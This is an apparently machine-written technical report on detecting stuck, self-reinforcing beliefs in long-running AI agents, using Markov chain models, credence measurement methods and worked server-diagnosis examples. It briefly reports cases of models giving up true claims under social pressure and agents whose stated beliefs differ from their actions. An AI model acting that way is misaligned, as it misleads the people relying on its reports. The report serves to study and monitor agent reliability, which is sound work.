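# Detecting absorbing states in the belief dynamics of long-running autonomous agents

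## What it means for an agent's belief to be stuck

In probability theory, an absorbing state is a state that a process never leaves once it has entered it. The idea is useful for studying autonomous agents, which are AI systems that choose their own actions over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent that runs for days or weeks works largely from notes it wrote itself, so its conclusions affect what it does next and what it later reads. A mistaken conclusion can persist through this cycle, and the people running the agent then need a way to distinguish it from a conclusion that persists because it is true.

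Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT recorded a small, clear case in *Is this machine playing?* (2026). They left thirteen copies of an agent, Eko, on a simulated island for thirty hours each with no task. Each copy could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects, including twelve cubes. One copy, Agent 7, wrongly concluded in its memory file that placing blocks does not stack them reliably and that it should throw them into position instead. When the researchers later had the agents build towers, Agent 7 was among the weakest builders. They then erased every mention of the claim from its files and gave the edited and intact versions five one-hour runs each to build the tallest tower they could. The edited version built taller towers, and the difference was statistically significant.

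We can only guess how the note began. A copy that started the tower task with an empty memory also had a block land in the wrong place, then found that stacking works once the height is exact. Agent 7 may have had the same failure and stopped before learning that the height was the problem.

The erasure had an effect because of how Eko runs. Every copy uses the same underlying model, which is never retrained. At any moment the model can draw only on its context, the text in front of it. The system wipes that context every hour and keeps only the files. At the start of the next hour, the software puts the agent's full knowledge file back into the context, along with a one-line summary of each past event. The agent reads this, acts, receives an observation from the island as text, and writes new notes for the following hour. In this cycle, called a belief loop, stored beliefs shape the agent's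 actions and notes, which then shape its next beliefs.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, write the memory step of such a loop as a formula:

*p*ₜ = *f*(*g*, *p*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

The new memory *p*ₜ depends on the task *g*, the previous memory, the previous action *a* and the latest observation *o*, and *f* is the language model that rewrites the memory. The previous memory also affects the new one indirectly, because the agent read it before choosing its action, and the action determines much of what the agent can observe. For example, an agent that throws its blocks learns very little about placing them. This can lead to what *Belief Memory* (2026) calls a "self-reinforcing error", in which the agent acts on a stored conclusion and so produces observations that seem to support it.

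True notes pass through the same loop as false ones. When Cloos and colleagues erased a correct technique from Agent 2's files, a way of making extra blocks by throwing the rock hard, its average fell from six towers to two while its scores on the other tasks held. So the text in the files does affect what the agents do. But the researchers removed Agent 7's belief by hand rather than showing the agent a run of successful placements and observing its response, and all five runs started from a single history of notes. The experiment establishes that the belief was stored in the memory file and did harm, but not whether Agent 7 could have corrected it unaided. Addressing that question requires some definitions.

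### The states a belief can be in

Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers and is trying to find out why they crash at night. Its *credence* in a claim is the probability it gives to that claim, such as 0.8 for "the database is causing the crashes". Its *belief state* is the measured description of what it believes at one step, including any memory that affects the next step. In this example, the belief state is the 0.8 together with the notes the agent will read tomorrow.

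A *Markov chain* is a process that moves between states at random, where the probability of each move depends only on the present state. The server agent's diagnosis behaves as a Markov chain if knowing last week's belief state as well as today's would not improve a prediction of tomorrow's. The state has to include the agent's notes because two agents with the same credence of 0.8 but different notes may well hold different opinions the next day.

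A *transient state* is one that the process eventually leaves for good. "No idea yet" is normally transient, because the agent soon forms a suspicion and does not go back to having none. An *absorbing state* is one that the process never leaves once it has entered. For example, the agent might write "database, case closed" and then blame the database for every crash, whatever the logs contain. Several states can also form an *absorbing set*, which the process can move within but never leave. The agent might never check the network again but keep switching its suspicion between the database's settings, version and driver, which looks open-minded from close up.

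A *metastable state* is one that the process can leave, but usually only after a long time relative to the purpose at hand. Suppose the server agent reconsiders once a minute, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each time of dropping the database theory. This probability per step is the state's *escape rate*. On average, the theory will last about a week. After a thirty-hour run, the agent would still hold it about five times in six, and its log would look the same as if it could never drop the theory. Because a finite log can't prove that a state is absorbing, the term should be used sparingly for real agents.

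An *attractor* is a pattern that a loop tends to return to, and its *basin* is the set of starting points from which it does so. If an engineer deletes the note blaming the database, and the agent writes it again after reading its old logs, the note is an attractor. Any set of files that still includes those logs is probably in its basin.

*Lock-in* means that a belief persists even when the agent receives evidence that should change it. For example, an agent that believes the database causes server crashes might still blame it after learning that the servers crashed while the database was switched off. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more strictly, for the irreversible entrenchment of a belief in whole populations of people and AI systems that learn from one another. The weaker sense is the useful one for a single agent observed for a few weeks, because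 nobody can check in that time whether a belief is irreversible. The opposite of a locked-in belief is a *revisable* one, which would change within a stated time if adequate contrary evidence became available. In the example, an agent with a revisable belief would read about the crash and stop blaming the database by the next day.

### Credences of 0 and 1

The simplest absorbing belief arises from the arithmetic of updating and requires no memory files. The standard rule for changing a credence in light of evidence is conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that the rule sets the credence of every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1. Scaling up zero gives zero, so a possibility with no credence never gets any back. A claim with a credence of exactly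 1 therefore stays at 1, because all of its alternatives have zero credence.

The calculation is easiest in odds, the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its negation. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.999 in a claim, which means odds of 999 to 1, and sees something 100 times more likely if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 100, so the odds fall to 9.99 to 1, a credence of about 0.91. A second such observation, independent of the first, lowers the credence to about 0.09, and a third lowers it to about 0.001. If the credence starts at exactly 1, Bayes' rule in its ordinary form gives (1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.01 + 0 × 1) = 1, so the credence stays at 1 after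 any number of such observations.

Evidence can still change a credence of 0.999, but not a credence of 1. An agent could move from the first to the second by accident. If its notes keep credences to two decimal places, 0.999 is saved as 1.00, and a later step that reads this value literally will treat the belief as certain. Storing bare conclusions has a similar effect. According to *Belief Memory*, existing agent memories commonly store each entry as one definite conclusion and discard the alternatives, so a hunch and a proof look the same when the agent next reads them.

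Many philosophers would forbid such credences under a norm called Regularity, which holds that any logically consistent claim should have a credence above zero. The norm is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that conditionalization violates it, since learning that something happened sends the credence that it did not happen to zero. Someone who spreads their credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin also gives zero credence to the coin being exactly fair, without any obvious incoherence. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can never revise a credence of 0 or 1, even though holding one is not always a mistake.

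Language models do not carry out this arithmetic when they rewrite their notes, and how confident they sound is a poor guide to what evidence will change their beliefs. Eko's Agent 10 reported that it had kept two blocks in the air through ten cycles of juggling, called the feat "bulletproof", and built a monument to it. A longer test then recorded fifty cycles in 2.4 seconds, but a single real throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed the contradiction, worked out that it had mostly been grabbing the blocks back before they had gone anywhere, and cancelled the record.

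### Settled or stuck

How long a belief has stayed the same shows very little about whether it is stuck. Agent 9 noted, under the label "verified", that walking into a block does not push it, which is true and which the agent had tried. Agent 12 noted, under the same label, that jumping lifts its body about two centimetres and is useless for climbing, but other copies climbed the island's platforms by jumping repeatedly. Agent 12 later turned its note into advice ("Don't waste time trying to walk onto mesas") and never got onto one in thirty hours. Both beliefs could look equally constant when plotted hour by hour.

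How much a belief changes is neither good nor bad in itself. Choi and colleagues argue that agreement between one memory and the next does not show that an agent's beliefs are sound, because a claim can recur simply through copying. But they do not want agents to forget more, since an agent that has finished a necessary step needs to keep remembering it even when nothing it can currently observe confirms it. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a related point about changes of setting in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*. A driving skill should survive a change of surroundings, while an agent that has learned from academic conversations to read "X" as a mathematical symbol should drop that reading when the conversation turns to social media.

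The better test is whether the belief would change if adequate contrary evidence arrived. In the rest of this report, a belief is settled if it would change in that case and stuck if it would not.

Evidence against a belief can be called adequate if updating on it by Bayes' rule would lower the credence below 0.5. For a belief that warrants a credence of 0.999, this takes two independent observations, each 100 times more likely if the belief is false than if it is true. The calculation must start from the credence that the evidence warrants, not the credence the agent reports. Otherwise, no evidence could be adequate against a reported credence of 1, and an agent that never gave up such a belief would not count as stuck.

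"Arrived" is also ambiguous, because a tester can either show the agent the evidence or leave it in the environment and see whether the agent finds it. Choi and colleagues followed an agent, built on a small language model, whose memory recorded that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent's rewritten memory corrected the room but kept the substance. Further observations of the empty pot did not change this claim, which eventually became vague and then disappeared without being corrected. This was lock-in while it lasted, but not absorption, because it ended. The researchers picked out this single episode afterwards, so it does not show how common the fault is. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) treats the same failure, under the name "belief inertia", as a key weakness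 of agents that act in simulated environments.

Unlike the first agent, which no longer gave evidence any weight, Agent 12 no longer received any. It might have changed its mind at once if someone had shown it a successful jump, but nobody did. The evidence was available for thirty hours, and the agent did not go and get it because it had told itself not to bother. The definition of "revisable" covers both cases because it requires evidence to be available, whether or not anyone delivers it.

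To count as unstuck, a belief also has to change in the agent's actions, because an agent can state the correct belief and still act on the old one. *STALE* (2026) tested whether models notice that a later observation has made an earlier memory out of date without explicitly contradicting it, and found a wide gap between retrieving the newer evidence and acting on it. The best model scored 55.2 percent overall.

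Changing beliefs easily is not a virtue either. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to argue models out of five well-established claims using social pressure and general scepticism, but no evidence against the claims. In some conversations, models gave up all five, including 2 + 2 = 4, and some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user appealed to friendship. Newer models sometimes held out longer. A belief that changes in this way has not passed the test, because the model had no adequate reason to change it.

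Some cases do pass. Agent 9 had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed. It later tried again from higher up, succeeded, and used the rock as a step to the highest point on the island.

### In what sense an agent believes

None of this requires a language model to have a mind. Sokol and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it endorses the claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use the stricter and more useful condition that one hidden number per case, a degree of belief, can predict the model's answers. They tested this by giving each model sixteen differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, in settings such as kidney-disease screening. For the most capable models, the number typically ranked held-out answers correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time. It predicted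 the answers of weaker models much less well. In this sense, "the agent believes the database is at fault" is shorthand for a forecast about many things the agent will write and do, and we should not use the word "believes" where that forecast fails.

An agent's belief belongs to the underlying model together with its context and files, so asking the model without them reveals little about what a month-old agent thinks. Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs shift as a model reasons, which means a running instance can differ from the underlying model. Eko reports that thirteen copies of one model ended up with different views about jumping and stacking.

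Testing whether an agent's belief is stuck takes several steps, and their order matters. The investigator first measures the belief and divides it into states, then calculates whether and how soon the loop is likely to reach an absorbing state. Next, the investigator identifies the mechanism that holds the belief in place and checks the logs for warning signs. The investigator then perturbs the loop to see whether the belief returns, and supplies outside input, which is information whose content the agent's earlier beliefs neither produced nor selected. Monitoring continues for as long as the agent runs.

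## Choosing what counts as the belief and dividing it into states

To find out whether the server agent's diagnosis is stuck, an investigator has to measure the diagnosis at every step and choose a rule for sorting the measurements into states. The same loop can look absorbing or free to move, depending on the measurement and the rule.

### Ways of measuring the belief

In the simplest method, the investigator copies the agent's context and files, asks the copy how probable it is that the database is causing the crashes, and then deletes the copy so that the answer never enters the running agent's notes. Smolin and Wilder found that probabilities stated in words measure a model's underlying degree of belief fairly well, especially in the most capable models. A single answer is still noisy, because the same model may write 80 percent once and 70 percent the next time.

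Reading the model's token probabilities avoids this noise. A language model writes in small units of text called tokens, and it computes a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, asked eight open models for a two-digit percentage from 00 to 99. He did not let them write the number, but computed the average of all hundred possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

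*x* = (1/99) Σ Σ (10*d*₁ + *d*₂) · *p*(*d*₁ | ctx) · *p*(*d*₂ | ctx, *d*₁)

Here *x* is the credence, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the first and second digits, both sums run from 0 to 9, and ctx is everything in the model's context. If a model is equally likely to write 70 or 80, its credence is 75/99, or about 0.76. Repeated readings of the same stored context agreed to within 0.005.

The method needs token probabilities, which the companies behind the largest closed models often do not fully provide. It also takes the answer before the model has reasoned about the question, and reasoning can change the belief. Averaging loses information because a model that splits its probability evenly between 05 and 95 gets a credence of about 0.5, the same as a model whose probability is concentrated around 50. The formula also converts an answer of 99 to a credence of 1, so it can't distinguish a very strong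 belief from certainty, even though only certainty is absorbing under Bayes' rule.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* describes a yes/no version. The researchers appended a question such as "Is the key currently in the box?" to the agent's history and subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes". Because the wording of some questions makes "yes" more likely, they then measured the same difference without the history and subtracted it. In 100 sampled cases, the result agreed with the agent's next written thought 96 percent of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92 percent when it implied "yes". They also tested cases where the agent went on to ignore an observation. The belief was close to neutral before the agent acted, firmly wrong after it acted but before it saw the result, and still wrong afterward. Readings are therefore comparable only if the investigator takes them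 at the same point in every cycle.

Existing logs require a different method, in which a second model reads the agent's written reasoning and estimates its beliefs. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* for five models choosing chemistry and biology experiments. For each ingredient or setting, the second model estimated the probability that the agent thought it belonged to the best candidate. These separate probabilities can't capture a belief such as "this temperature is good, but only with that ingredient".

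Judging also adds noise, which can look like a change of mind. When Akke and colleagues simulated a perfectly Bayesian agent and added typical judging noise to its beliefs, the standard statistics wrongly showed it overreacting to evidence, so they had to correct for the noise. Noise can also make a constant belief appear to change state. If an agent's credence stays at 0.9 and the investigator draws a boundary at 0.9, the readings will keep crossing it.

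Someone with access to the model's activations can study its beliefs without relying on its words. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a belief from the activations. But probes usually need labelled examples, so part of their output may come from the labels and not from the model. They can also compare activations between runs. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions and measured how similar its activations were at the fourth step. Higher similarity went with less variation in the length of the runs (a correlation of −0.35). The similarity of the texts the runs had retrieved was a better predictor (−0.63), and the activations added almost nothing once the researchers controlled for it. Activation similarity was also about as high on questions the agent consistently got wrong as on those it got right. The measure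 indicates that runs have converged, but not which claim they converged on or whether that claim is true.

None of these readings of a single claim shows which alternatives the agent still considers. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) defines a belief as a set of probabilities over all the candidates in a guessing game, where the model secretly picks a target and answers yes/no questions about it. The most probable candidate can change during the game even while the model's answers remain consistent. For the server agent, the candidates might be the database's settings, its version, its driver, the network and "something else". Tracking all five probabilities would reveal the absorbing set of three database theories, whereas tracking credence in the driver theory alone would show only that it changes. The probabilities can't identify an explanation missing from the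 list, which is a reason to include "something else".

The fullest record of an agent's belief is the text of its memory file. *Seeing Isn't Believing* also tested agents that write out their belief state at each step and carry it forward in place of the full history. Their prompts still included a list of past actions, so the agents carried forward slightly more than the written belief. Two memory files almost never match word for word, so if every version counts as its own state, states almost never recur and the investigator has almost no repeated transitions to count.

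### When statements and actions disagree

An agent's stated credence may leave out information that affects its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this by asking models for the probability that a patient had a disease and then, in a separate context, for a decision about the same patient. Suppose a model gives two patients a 30 percent chance of being ill but orders treatment only for the one who turns out to be ill. If this happens regularly, the model is using information that its stated probability leaves out. They found such a gap across four medical settings, though it was small for the strongest models. The earlier *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) reported systematic inconsistencies between what models said about trust and how they played a trust game, and suggested that reasoning models might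 be more consistent.

Actions are not always the better guide, however. Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the experiments their models chose, and these inferred beliefs correlated well with the judge's estimates (0.76). But the models mentioned exploring in 92 percent of their reasoning traces, and the strength of that intention was unrelated to two of three measures of how much they explored. The researchers attribute this to a lack of ability, because the models kept choosing candidates close to those already in their context. Telling the models to explore made no difference, but removing past results from the context brought actions closer to intentions in models that had a statistical tool. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the repetitive choices that the models considered the matter settled.

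Recording both the agent's stated credence and its actions is safest. For example, one state can be defined as giving the database theory a credence of 0.3 but still restarting the database after every crash. An agent that never leaves this state is stuck in the sense that matters to the server operators, because it keeps restarting the database despite its stated doubts.

### Why credence alone is not enough

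Suppose two copies of the server agent both have a credence of 0.8 in the database theory. The first copy's notes end with "network logs not read yet, check tomorrow", and the second's with "network ruled out, do not recheck". The network logs contain an observation that is 100 times more likely if the database is not at fault than if it is. The first copy reads the logs, and its odds fall from 4:1 to 0.04:1, which is a credence of about 0.04. The second copy never reads them and stays at 0.8.

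Suppose an investigator records only the credence, and half of all runs have each kind of note. Half of the agents at 0.8 leave that state the next day, so the fitted chain has an escape rate of 0.5 and predicts that about one run in a thousand will still be there after ten days, when in fact half will be. Recording only the credence hides an absorbing state by merging it with a transient one. The sequence of credences is also not a Markov chain, because an agent at 0.8 for a second day in a row must have the second kind of note, so knowing yesterday's state improves the prediction for tomorrow.

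Dhayalkar found that simulated populations of agents with identical starting credences ended up with different beliefs when only the phrasing of their messages changed.

The state has to include the files the agent will read, anything left in its context, and any tasks it has scheduled for itself. The best time to measure it is when the context holds the least, which for Eko, the island agent, is just after the hourly wipe. The state also has to include the agent's surroundings, since an agent next to a tower of blocks will spend the next hour differently from one with the same notes on an empty beach.

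No log is long enough for the investigator to treat every possible file as a separate state, so they have to choose a few features that affect what happens next. For the server agent, these could be whether its credence is low, medium or high, whether its notes list an alternative still to check, and whether they discourage checking, which together give twelve states. The investigator can use the data to partly test whether twelve are enough.

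### Turning logs into a Markov chain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a pipeline that fits an absorbing Markov chain to the logs of AI agents to estimate how reliably they complete tasks. The chain's two absorbing states, success and fatal failure, are labels already attached to each run, so the pipeline does not discover absorbing states. Researchers studying beliefs can still use its method for building and checking a chain.

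The pipeline first converts each step of a log into a list of numbers, or features. These can come from simple rules that record, for example, which tool the agent used and whether it got an error, or from a language model that encodes the text of the step. The pipeline then groups similar steps into clusters, which become the states. It tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer each step is to its own cluster than to the next nearest.

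Next, it counts how often each state follows each other state and converts the counts into probabilities:

*Q*ᵢⱼ = (*c*ᵢⱼ + α) / (*c*ᵢ + α(*m* + 2))

*Q*ᵢⱼ is the estimated probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, *c*ᵢⱼ is the number of such moves in the logs, *c*ᵢ is the number of moves out of or within state *i*, and *m* is the number of clusters. The 2 stands for success and failure. The constant α, which the pipeline sets to 1, adds one imaginary observation of every possible move. This is Laplace smoothing, which prevents a move from getting zero probability just because it has not happened yet.

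Two checks follow. The first asks whether the present state is enough to predict the next one. The pipeline fits a first-order chain, which uses only the present state, and a second-order chain, which also uses the state before it. It compares them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for extra parameters:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(*k*₂ − *k*₁)

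Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted chain assigns to the observed sequence, and *k* is the number of free parameters. The pipeline accepts the first-order chain if ΔAIC is positive. In the server example, this check could detect the missing notes, because yesterday's state helps predict tomorrow's.

The second check, a timing test, uses the chain to predict how many steps successful runs take to first reach success. It compares this prediction with the logs using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The chain passes if the *p*-value is above 0.05. It must pass both checks because the timing test alone can miss second-order dependence. On 15 sets of artificial logs from a second-order process, the timing test rejected none of the first-order chains, while AIC rejected all of them. On 30 artificial sets from a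 first-order process, the combined check accepted every chain.

Finally, the pipeline computes two intervals for each probability, one from the smoothed counts and one from repeatedly resampling whole runs and refitting the chain. In its illustrative examples, the typical 95 percent interval was about 0.11 wide. That is narrow enough for common moves but too wide to distinguish an escape rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero. Once a chain has passed, standard formulas based on its fundamental matrix, which the next section explains, give the probability of absorption and the expected time until it happens.

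For its main validation, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* used synthetic logs imitating seven agent frameworks, with 400 runs for each. The pipeline fitted a chain to half of the runs and predicted the share of the other half that would have succeeded by each step. The largest error for any framework was 0.053, the median was 0.048, and all seven chains passed the timing test. However, the logs were generated by true absorbing Markov chains with some noise added. The result shows that the pipeline can recover such a chain when there is one, but not that real agents' logs, let alone their beliefs, behave like one.

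A belief loop usually has no labelled success or failure, so an investigator would have to choose another event for the timing test, such as the first day the agent writes "case closed". Data will also be scarce, since all the Eko runs together give only 377 hourly transitions.

### Errors that create or hide absorbing states

Clusters that are too coarse can make a belief look absorbing when it is still changing, and they can also hide an absorbing state. Putting every note that blames the database into one state makes the belief look absorbing even while the agent's credence falls from 0.95 to 0.6. Merging "network still to check" with "do not recheck" hides a state that is absorbing, as in the example of the two copies. The silhouette score does little to catch these errors because it measures whether notes look alike, not whether they lead to the same behaviour. Two files that differ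 by the words "do not" look very much alike.

When clusters are too fine, an agent that only moves between three versions of the database theory appears to keep changing state. The last state in each log may also appear only once, with no recorded exit, and be mistaken for an absorbing state. Fine clusters also weaken the AIC check. With five clusters and two outcomes, the first-order chain has 30 free parameters and the second-order chain has 150, so the second-order chain has the lower AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 120. With twenty clusters, the required gain is 7,980, which is impossible with a short log, so the first-order chain passes whether or not it is adequate. A sensible precaution is to refit the chain with several groupings and distrust any absorbing state that appears in only one of them.

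Pooling all the data into one chain assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time (time-homogeneity). Suppose the server agent abandons the database theory on 20 percent of days in the first fortnight and never in the second. If it spends equally many days holding the theory in each period, the pooled escape rate is 10 percent, which predicts that the theory will last ten days on average, even though the agent had stopped abandoning it by the second fortnight. Conversely, a belief that the agent would abandon if the environment changed can look absorbing. If the network was healthy throughout the period covered by the logs, the agent had no reason to give up the database theory. The timing test can detect some kinds of drift, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends splitting the logs into periods if a check fails. Fitting the first and second halves separately is worth doing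 even when both checks pass.

When a run stops early, the investigator doesn't know what would have happened next. Suppose ten copies adopt the database theory, six drop it within a week, and four still hold it when the experiment ends. Counting the four as absorbed assumes an absorbing state, while leaving them out makes it seem that every copy escapes. TraceToChain sensibly counts the transitions observed before the cut-off and doesn't assign the run an outcome. But its timing test uses only runs that reached success, so it leaves out any that got stuck.

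Laplace smoothing gives every fitted state some probability of exit, so none of them can be absorbing, whatever the data. Suppose there are five clusters, and an agent spends 1,000 consecutive steps in one of them. The formula gives six imaginary exits out of 1,007 observations, an escape rate of 0.006, so the predicted stay is about 168 steps. If that rate were right, the agent would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of staying for all 1,000 steps. The interval computed from the same counts runs from roughly 0.002 to 0.012, which excludes zero even though the agent never left. Lowering the smoothing constant α from 1 to 0.01 raises the predicted stay to nearly 17,000 steps on the same data.

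Without smoothing, the estimated escape rate is exactly zero, which 1,000 steps can't establish either. It is better to report the raw counts, here 1,000 steps and no exits, and the highest escape rate that is still plausible. At a rate of 0.003 per step, the agent would have stayed for all 1,000 steps about one time in twenty, so the log is consistent with any rate from zero to about 0.003.

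## Calculating whether and when a belief is absorbed

Once an investigator has divided a belief loop into states and estimated the probability of each move between them, matrix algebra gives the chance that the belief ends in each absorbing state and how long that takes on average. *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a free textbook chapter from LibreTexts, explains the method.

An absorbing Markov chain has at least one absorbing state, and every other state can reach one. Such a chain reaches an absorbing state with probability 1. This is because, for some number of steps *m*, absorption within *m* steps is possible from every starting state. If *p* is the highest chance, from any starting state, of avoiding absorption for *m* steps, then *p* is below 1. The chance of avoiding it for 2*m* steps is at most *p*², for 3*m* steps at most *p*³, and so on towards zero. So if the server agent can always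 reach a state where it closes the case, it will eventually close it, rightly or wrongly. The remaining task is to calculate which conclusion it closes on, and when.

### The fundamental matrix

The investigator lists the transient states first and the absorbing states last, which divides the table of transition probabilities into four blocks (the canonical form):

| | to transient | to absorbing |
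|---|---|---|
| from transient | **Q** | **R** |
| from absorbing | **0** | **I** |

**Q** holds the probabilities of moving between transient states, and **R** holds the probabilities of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one. An absorbing state leads only to itself, so the block **0** contains only zeros and **I** is an identity matrix.

Multiplying **Q** by itself gives the probability of being in each transient state two steps later, **Q**³ gives it three steps later, and so on. Adding up all these probabilities gives the *fundamental matrix*:

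**N** = **I** + **Q** + **Q**² + … = (**I** − **Q**)⁻¹

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of **N** is the expected number of steps the process spends in state *j* before absorption if it starts in state *i*, counting the starting step. The formula is the matrix version of 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). An agent that stays undecided with probability 0.9 each day and otherwise closes the case spends 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 days undecided on average.

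Two more products answer the investigator's questions:

**t** = **N1** and **B** = **NR**

Here **1** is a column of ones, so **N1** sums each row of **N** to give the expected number of steps before absorption. **NR** multiplies the expected number of steps in each transient state by the probability of jumping from there to a given absorbing state in one step, then adds the results. This sum is the expected number of jumps into that absorbing state. Because the process can make such a jump only once, the sum is also the probability of ending there.

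### A worked example

Suppose the network is causing the crashes. Each day the server agent is either undecided (U), leaning towards the wrong explanation, the database (W), or leaning towards the right one (R). It can also close the case, which leaves it fixed on the wrong explanation (L) or the right one (C). The probabilities below are invented. In them, a lean towards the wrong explanation becomes fixed twice as fast as a lean towards the right one, perhaps because restarting the database stops the crashes for a few hours.

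| From | U | W | R | L | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| R | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows and columns are **Q**, and the last two columns of those rows are the matrix **R**, in bold to distinguish it from the state R. Inverting **I** − **Q** gives the expected number of days in each transient state, and the two products give the rest:

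| Start | Days in U | Days in W | Days in R | Total days | Ends in L | Ends in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 5.00 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 11.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| W | 1.67 | 4.44 | 1.11 | 7.22 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| R | 3.33 | 2.22 | 5.56 | 11.11 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

From U, the chance of ending in L is 2/3 and the mean time to absorption is 35/3 days. The agent has no initial bias towards the database, and it spends an average of 3.33 days leaning each way. But its daily probability of closing the case is 0.2 when it leans wrong and 0.1 when it leans right, so it is twice as likely to settle on the wrong conclusion. An agent that already leans towards the right answer still ends up fixed on the wrong one 44 percent of the time.

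The 2/3 is easy to check by hand. Let *u*, *w* and *r* be the chances of ending in L from U, W and R. Each is an average over the next day's possibilities:

*u* = 0.6*u* + 0.2*w* + 0.2*r*

*w* = 0.1*u* + 0.7*w* + 0.2

*r* = 0.2*u* + 0.7*r*

The third equation gives *r* = 2*u*/3 and the second gives *w* = (*u* + 2)/3. Putting both into the first gives *u* = 2/3.

Someone who has to review the agent by a certain date needs to know the probability of absorption by then. For a deadline of *d* steps, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* calculates this probability as (**I** − **Q**ᵈ)**NR**. After ten days, an agent that started undecided has settled permanently on the database with probability 0.39, on the network with probability 0.19, and on neither with probability 0.42.

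### Changing the transitions

The same calculation shows what a change to the agent would do. Each row of the next table shows the original chain with one change.

| Change | Ends in L, from U | Mean days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 11.7 |
| W to L falls to 0.1, and the agent stays in W instead | 0.60 | 16.0 |
| W to L falls to 0.1, and the agent returns to U instead | 0.50 | 17.5 |
| R to C rises to 0.2, and R to U falls to 0.1 | 0.50 | 8.75 |
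| W to L and R to C both halve, and the agent keeps leaning instead | 0.71 | 20.0 |

Making the agent reconsider from scratch works better than making it wait, because an agent that waits in W usually settles on the database as the cause later. Strengthening the right theory improves the odds of a correct conclusion as much as reconsidering the wrong one does, but it also halves the time an engineer has to step in. The mean time to absorption alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a loop works.

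The last row is the most realistic, because the agent's designer doesn't know which leaning is wrong and any rule will apply to both. Telling the agent to close cases more slowly raises the chance of a wrong conclusion, because in this chain the agent abandons the right theory twice as readily as the wrong one, and every extra day gives it another chance to do so. If the halved probabilities send the agent back to U, the chance of L stays at 2/3 and the process takes 23.3 days. A delay gives people more time to intervene, but it doesn't help the agent unless something during the delay favours the truth.

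*Measuring the Unmeasurable* adapts a standard result that approximates the effect of a small change as the size of the change, times the expected number of visits to the altered state, times the chance of success from the new destination. Moving 0.01 of probability from "W to L" to "W to U" should therefore raise the chance of C by about 0.01 × 3.33 × 0.33 = 0.0111, and the exact figure is 0.0115. For a move of 0.1, the approximation gives 0.11, but the exact figure is 0.17. The paper recommends this method only for screening, to find changes that deserve a new test.

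Errors in the estimated probabilities affect the result in the same way. If the true probability of moving from W to L is between 0.15 and 0.25, and the probability of returning to U changes to compensate, the chance of ending in L is between 0.60 and 0.71. An interval of that width was typical in the paper's illustrations, so the second decimal place in these results means little.

### What a quiet log can show

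The calculation assumes that L is absorbing. A single exit would refute this assumption, unless the exit was a measurement error. A log without exits only gives an upper limit on the escape rate, such as the earlier limit of 0.003 per step for 1,000 steps without an exit.

If the escape rate is *p* per step, the chance of seeing no exit in *n* steps is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a 95 percent upper bound on the escape rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and gave it for *n* above 30. After 300 steps without an exit, an escape rate of 1 percent per step is still plausible, and a belief with that rate lasts only 100 steps on average. Ruling out the 1 in 10,000 escape rate of the earlier server example would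 take 30,000 steps without an exit, or about three weeks at one step per minute. Agent 12, the island agent that gave up on jumping, had at most thirty chances to drop its note, one at each hourly rewrite, so its escape rate could still be about 10 percent an hour.

The upper bound is cautious for surgeons because the event they haven't seen is a bad one, but escaping a wrong belief is good, so here the bound is the most optimistic estimate consistent with the log. An engineer who uses 1 percent as the escape rate in a forecast will expect the agent to correct itself within about 100 steps, even though the same log is consistent with its never doing so. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns of this kind of error, where a bound chosen to be conservative backfires in a later calculation.

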